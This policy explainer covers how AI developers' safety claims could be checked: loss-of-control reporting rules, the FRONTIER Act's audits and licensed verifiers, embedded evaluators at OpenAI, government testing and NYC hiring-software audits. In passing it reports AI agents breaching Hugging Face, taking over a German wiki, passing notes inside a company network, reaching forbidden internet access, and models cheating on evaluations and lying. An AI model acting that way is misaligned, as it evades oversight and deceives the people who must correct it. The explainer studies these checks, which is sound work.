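The effect of such a change would depend on how legislators define loss of control. If the definition covers only unauthorized actions on other people's systems, developers would have to report the Hugging Face breach and probably the takeover of the German wiki, but not agents passing notes inside a company's own network, which was one of the earliest warning signs at OpenAI. If the definition covers every forbidden action, there could be too many reports to read, because OpenAI says that models commonly cheat during training and evaluations. Legislators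 could compromise by requiring a report whenever a model gets past a barrier meant to isolate it, whether or not it harms anyone. That rule would have led to a report of the forbidden internet access in May if the team that noticed it had told whoever files the company's reports.

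## What would make AI developers' reports checkable, and at what cost?

Requiring developers to report more incidents won't help if staff who notice incidents don't tell the people who file the reports. Several proposals would therefore let someone besides the developer's managers look for problems. Congress could require outside audits, developers could let evaluators work in their offices, government staff could test the models, and stronger legal protection could encourage employees to report what they know.

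### Audits required by law

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, contains the most detailed plan for audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July, after releasing a longer draft called the Great American AI Act in June.

The bill would require a yearly audit of every frontier developer that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The developer would hire the auditor, who would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would judge whether, given the developer's precautions, its models' expected benefits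 outweighed their catastrophic risks. The verifier is more likely than the auditor to catch a weak framework, because a developer whose framework requires very little can easily pass the audit.

Auditors and verifiers could examine systems and question staff as well as read documents. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to negotiate changes before officials saw it. The report would have to describe any significant limits on what the verifier could examine.

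The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that refused to give its verifier some records for 100 days could owe $100 million. If it had a 20% chance of paying that, the expected fine would be $20 million, and the developer would save money by handing over the records if doing so cost less than that. For a single violation in California, the expected fine at the same odds is $200,000.

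The bill would also make developers report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and the deadline starts only when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but said it still had flaws, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Much of the opposition concerns the bill's effect on the states. The July version would stop them from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the bill's targets.

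Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to blocking state AI laws for even three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one national standard instead. Schruers also thinks lawmakers should decide what an AI audit would measure before they require one.

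On November 19 Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1 and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that Obernolte still hopes to pass the summer's bill before a Congress with Democratic majorities begins work on January 3, 2027. Neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, a privacy advocate on the same panel, expects a comprehensive federal law within a year.

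Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several rival plans. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal standards agency to lead the testing and verification of models. Senator Maria Cantwell would require developers to promptly report loss of control and failures of critical safeguards. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists. To enforce the pause, officials would have to find undeclared training runs.

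### How much an auditor needs to see

The FRONTIER Act would give auditors whatever information is "reasonably necessary", but people could easily disagree about what that includes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tries to measure how much auditors gain from access to a model's internal calculations, more examples of its behavior, and more computing power of their own.

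They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. For each combination of the three resources, they tried a range of probes and recorded the best score. If two combinations give the same score, one can replace the other in that audit, so a developer that wants to protect one resource could offer more of another. Each score is a lower bound, since a better method might score higher with the same resources.

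In one test, Goyal and colleagues measured how well the probes could detect when a language model was lying, using transcripts from four models instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. Some probes received only the question, the reply and sometimes the probabilities the model had assigned to its words. Others also received one or more of the model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations it makes before producing each word. The score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.

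| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to 100 transcripts and one of the model's hidden layers scored slightly higher than an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Access to that layer raised the score by about 0.19 with 100 transcripts and 0.08 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so a developer could keep most of its model's internal calculations private without weakening this audit much.

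Other audits need different resources. Auditors estimating how differently a program treats two groups of people gained more from extra data and computing than from seeing inside the program, because the difference shows up in its decisions. But when a dishonest developer answered a query with the program's decision about a different case, probes given only that decision did no better than guessing, however much data they had. Access to the program's hidden layers helped, because those layers contain traces of the case it actually processed. Goyal and colleagues ran both tests on small, artificial programs, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier models.

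The high scores for lie detection are also optimistic, because a real auditor doesn't know in advance how a model will lie. With the most data and full access, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds, and more access sometimes made them worse. The experiment did not measure the value of company records or interviews, which an auditor would have needed to learn that OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs before the Hugging Face breach.

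### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will study whether training gave models a reason to work secretly against their developers, whether models have tried to do so inside the company, and whether OpenAI could detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behavior. METR will look at alignment and monitoring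 in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

This gives outsiders much more time than they had after the Hugging Face breach, when three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't query the main model involved. Apollo's team alone will put in 24 person-months, or roughly 500 working days. But the assessors will see less than an employee would. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved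 list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantial.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI also approves the members of many of the research teams and that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the list.

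Apollo has published some of its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish anything based on what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored an alert, no document mentions it, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't report what the engineer said. It can still tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

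Earlier agreements gave developers more control. METR (2026) noted in June that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators as recently as October 5, although Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". By October 8, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

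Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

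A company with the right to approve an evaluator's report can stop an unwelcome conclusion from appearing. If the company can only redact the report, it may still remove the evidence for that conclusion, but the evaluator can warn readers that evidence was removed.

More than 200 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for evaluators to have broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation. President Trump and leading AI executives endorsed independent evaluation in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", doesn't specify who should choose evaluators or what they may publish.

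### Government tests and employees' reports

Officials could test models without depending on developers for future work. In practice, the US government still needs developers' cooperation. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models from five large developers under voluntary agreements. Hatheway wants independent institutes to do more of this testing, and objects that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and focuses mainly on national security.

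Around the start of June 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In August the administration told companies that it wouldn't publish the rules for these reviews, Semafor reported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, called the arrangement "de facto licensing". Outsiders can't tell what a successful review means, which gives critics who want tougher oversight a different reason to object.

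A government laboratory could repeat a developer's tests on a model with its safeguards removed, which ordinary customers can't do. But testing models wouldn't show whether staff ignored alerts or left failures out of a report.

Employees may know both. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the June draft included whistleblower protection, but the narrower July bill has no such section. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Fiefia's proposal in Utah would also protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it in the next session.

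These protections could help an overseer learn about events that a developer hasn't reported, such as the agents' activity on the German wiki, which OpenAI employees knew about for weeks. But employees' reports, like pilots' reports to NASA, can't show how common such events are. The evidence from corporate fraud is also stronger for paying whistleblowers than for protecting them from retaliation.

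### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required any employer that uses AI to score or screen job applicants to have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. This law doesn't bar employers from using software with a low ratio, though other laws forbid discrimination.

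In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit. The others may not have been breaking the law, because it covers software only if it largely replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor in the decision. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. An applicant who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, considers itself exempt, or is ignoring the law.

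City officials also had trouble telling whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in these audits for *Auditing Work* (2024). Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software companies, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Better access to the software's internal calculations would not have solved these problems. The lie detection probes required access to the model's internals, but a bias audit mostly requires complete records of who applied and whom the software selected.

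The FRONTIER Act avoids some of these problems. It covers companies based on their spending, their revenue and the computing they use in training, which leaves less to judgment than the city's definition. It would also require the largest developers to use licensed verifiers. A developer can still miscount its computing, but a company with $10 billion in AI spending would struggle to argue that the law does not cover it.

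### Who chooses the auditor, and who checks the audit

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became much more honest when researchers assigned them to factories, paid them from a common pool and had engineers repeat some of their readings. None of the AI schemes includes all three measures.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Are findings re-checked? | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
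| Yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act | The developer | No routine re-check | Records, staff and systems |
| Licensed verifier in the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed firms | When officials order it | Records, staff and systems |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | OpenAI | No known requirement | Agreed parts of OpenAI's models and systems |
| CAISI's tests | The government does the testing | No known requirement | The models |
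| New York City's bias audits | The employer or software company | No routine re-check | Data on the software's selections |

The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the findings, but an auditor who reports bad news may still lose the next contract. This could be a bigger problem in AI than in Gujarat, because a verifier with five clients would lose a fifth of its business if one left. Congress could instead have the Under Secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registration.

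Its provision for re-checking is stronger. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" findings. This would deter careless or dishonest verifiers most if officials also chose some reports at random, instead of waiting until they were suspicious. If they re-checked 20% of reports at random and always caught the false ones, a verifier whose six required reports over three years were all false would have about a 26% chance of escaping detection. But a second verifier might miss the same problem, particularly if it relied on records the developer had selected.

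Auditors can examine a developer's conduct under both the FRONTIER Act and the embedded assessments. They could, for example, ask a monitoring team to show what happened after a particular alert, or plant a harmless test event and see whether anyone reports it. But neither arrangement guarantees that they will. The bill leaves the minimum requirements for a verifier's assessments to later regulations, so under a weak rule auditors could still mostly compare one company document with another.

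### What the checks would cost

Verification fees would be small for these companies. A developer just above the bill's higher threshold would be spending an average of more than $3 billion a year on AI, so even a verifier that cost $20 million a year would add only about 0.6%. Developers are more worried about losing their secrets. Reuters reported that they feared evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals, and that they had discussed having staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

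Those precautions are reasonable, but they don't require a developer to control the conclusions. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer redact the public version of a verifier's report while giving officials the full text on request. If an official thought a redaction went too far, the Under Secretary could compare the two versions and decide within 30 days. The public would still have to trust the Under Secretary, but would no longer have to rely solely on the developer and a firm it had hired.

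Every person with access to a model's weights also adds some risk of theft. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and machines without copying the weights. Some audits may require even less access, as the results with a single hidden layer suggest. An evaluator could still be careless or corrupt, but developers already accept that risk with their own staff.

A shortage of qualified auditors is harder to fix. Hatheway notes that private companies hire nearly 70% of new AI PhDs and own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Evaluators often depend on developers for access and computing power. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An inexperienced auditor might approve whatever the developer presents, but a rule against hiring from the industry would exclude many of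 the people who understand it.

This is a good reason to begin with the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act does for its verifiers. Those developers wouldn't have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for new clients. A verifier could also hire specialists for parts of the work, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Public money for computing and salaries would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. One version of the summer's federal legislation would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 through 2029, according to Vedomosti.

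Licensing doesn't prevent capture, in which overseers come to serve the industry they oversee. Officials might want American companies to move quickly, and verifiers might hope for jobs at the developers. The bill would require rules on conflicts of interest, and the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on verifiers' independence. The bill would also shield licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since damages could exceed any insurance they could get. But with the shield, a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its license, and officials may not find out that its work was bad until something goes wrong.

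An audit could also make people too confident. A regulator might stop asking questions about a model that a licensed verifier had approved, even if the verifier had never seen the most worrying evidence. The bill tries to limit this by making verifiers describe what they couldn't examine and file a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. Those warnings would help only if officials read beyond the favorable finding. Officials could also refuse to accept a low-risk finding when the verifier hadn't seen the evidence needed to support it.
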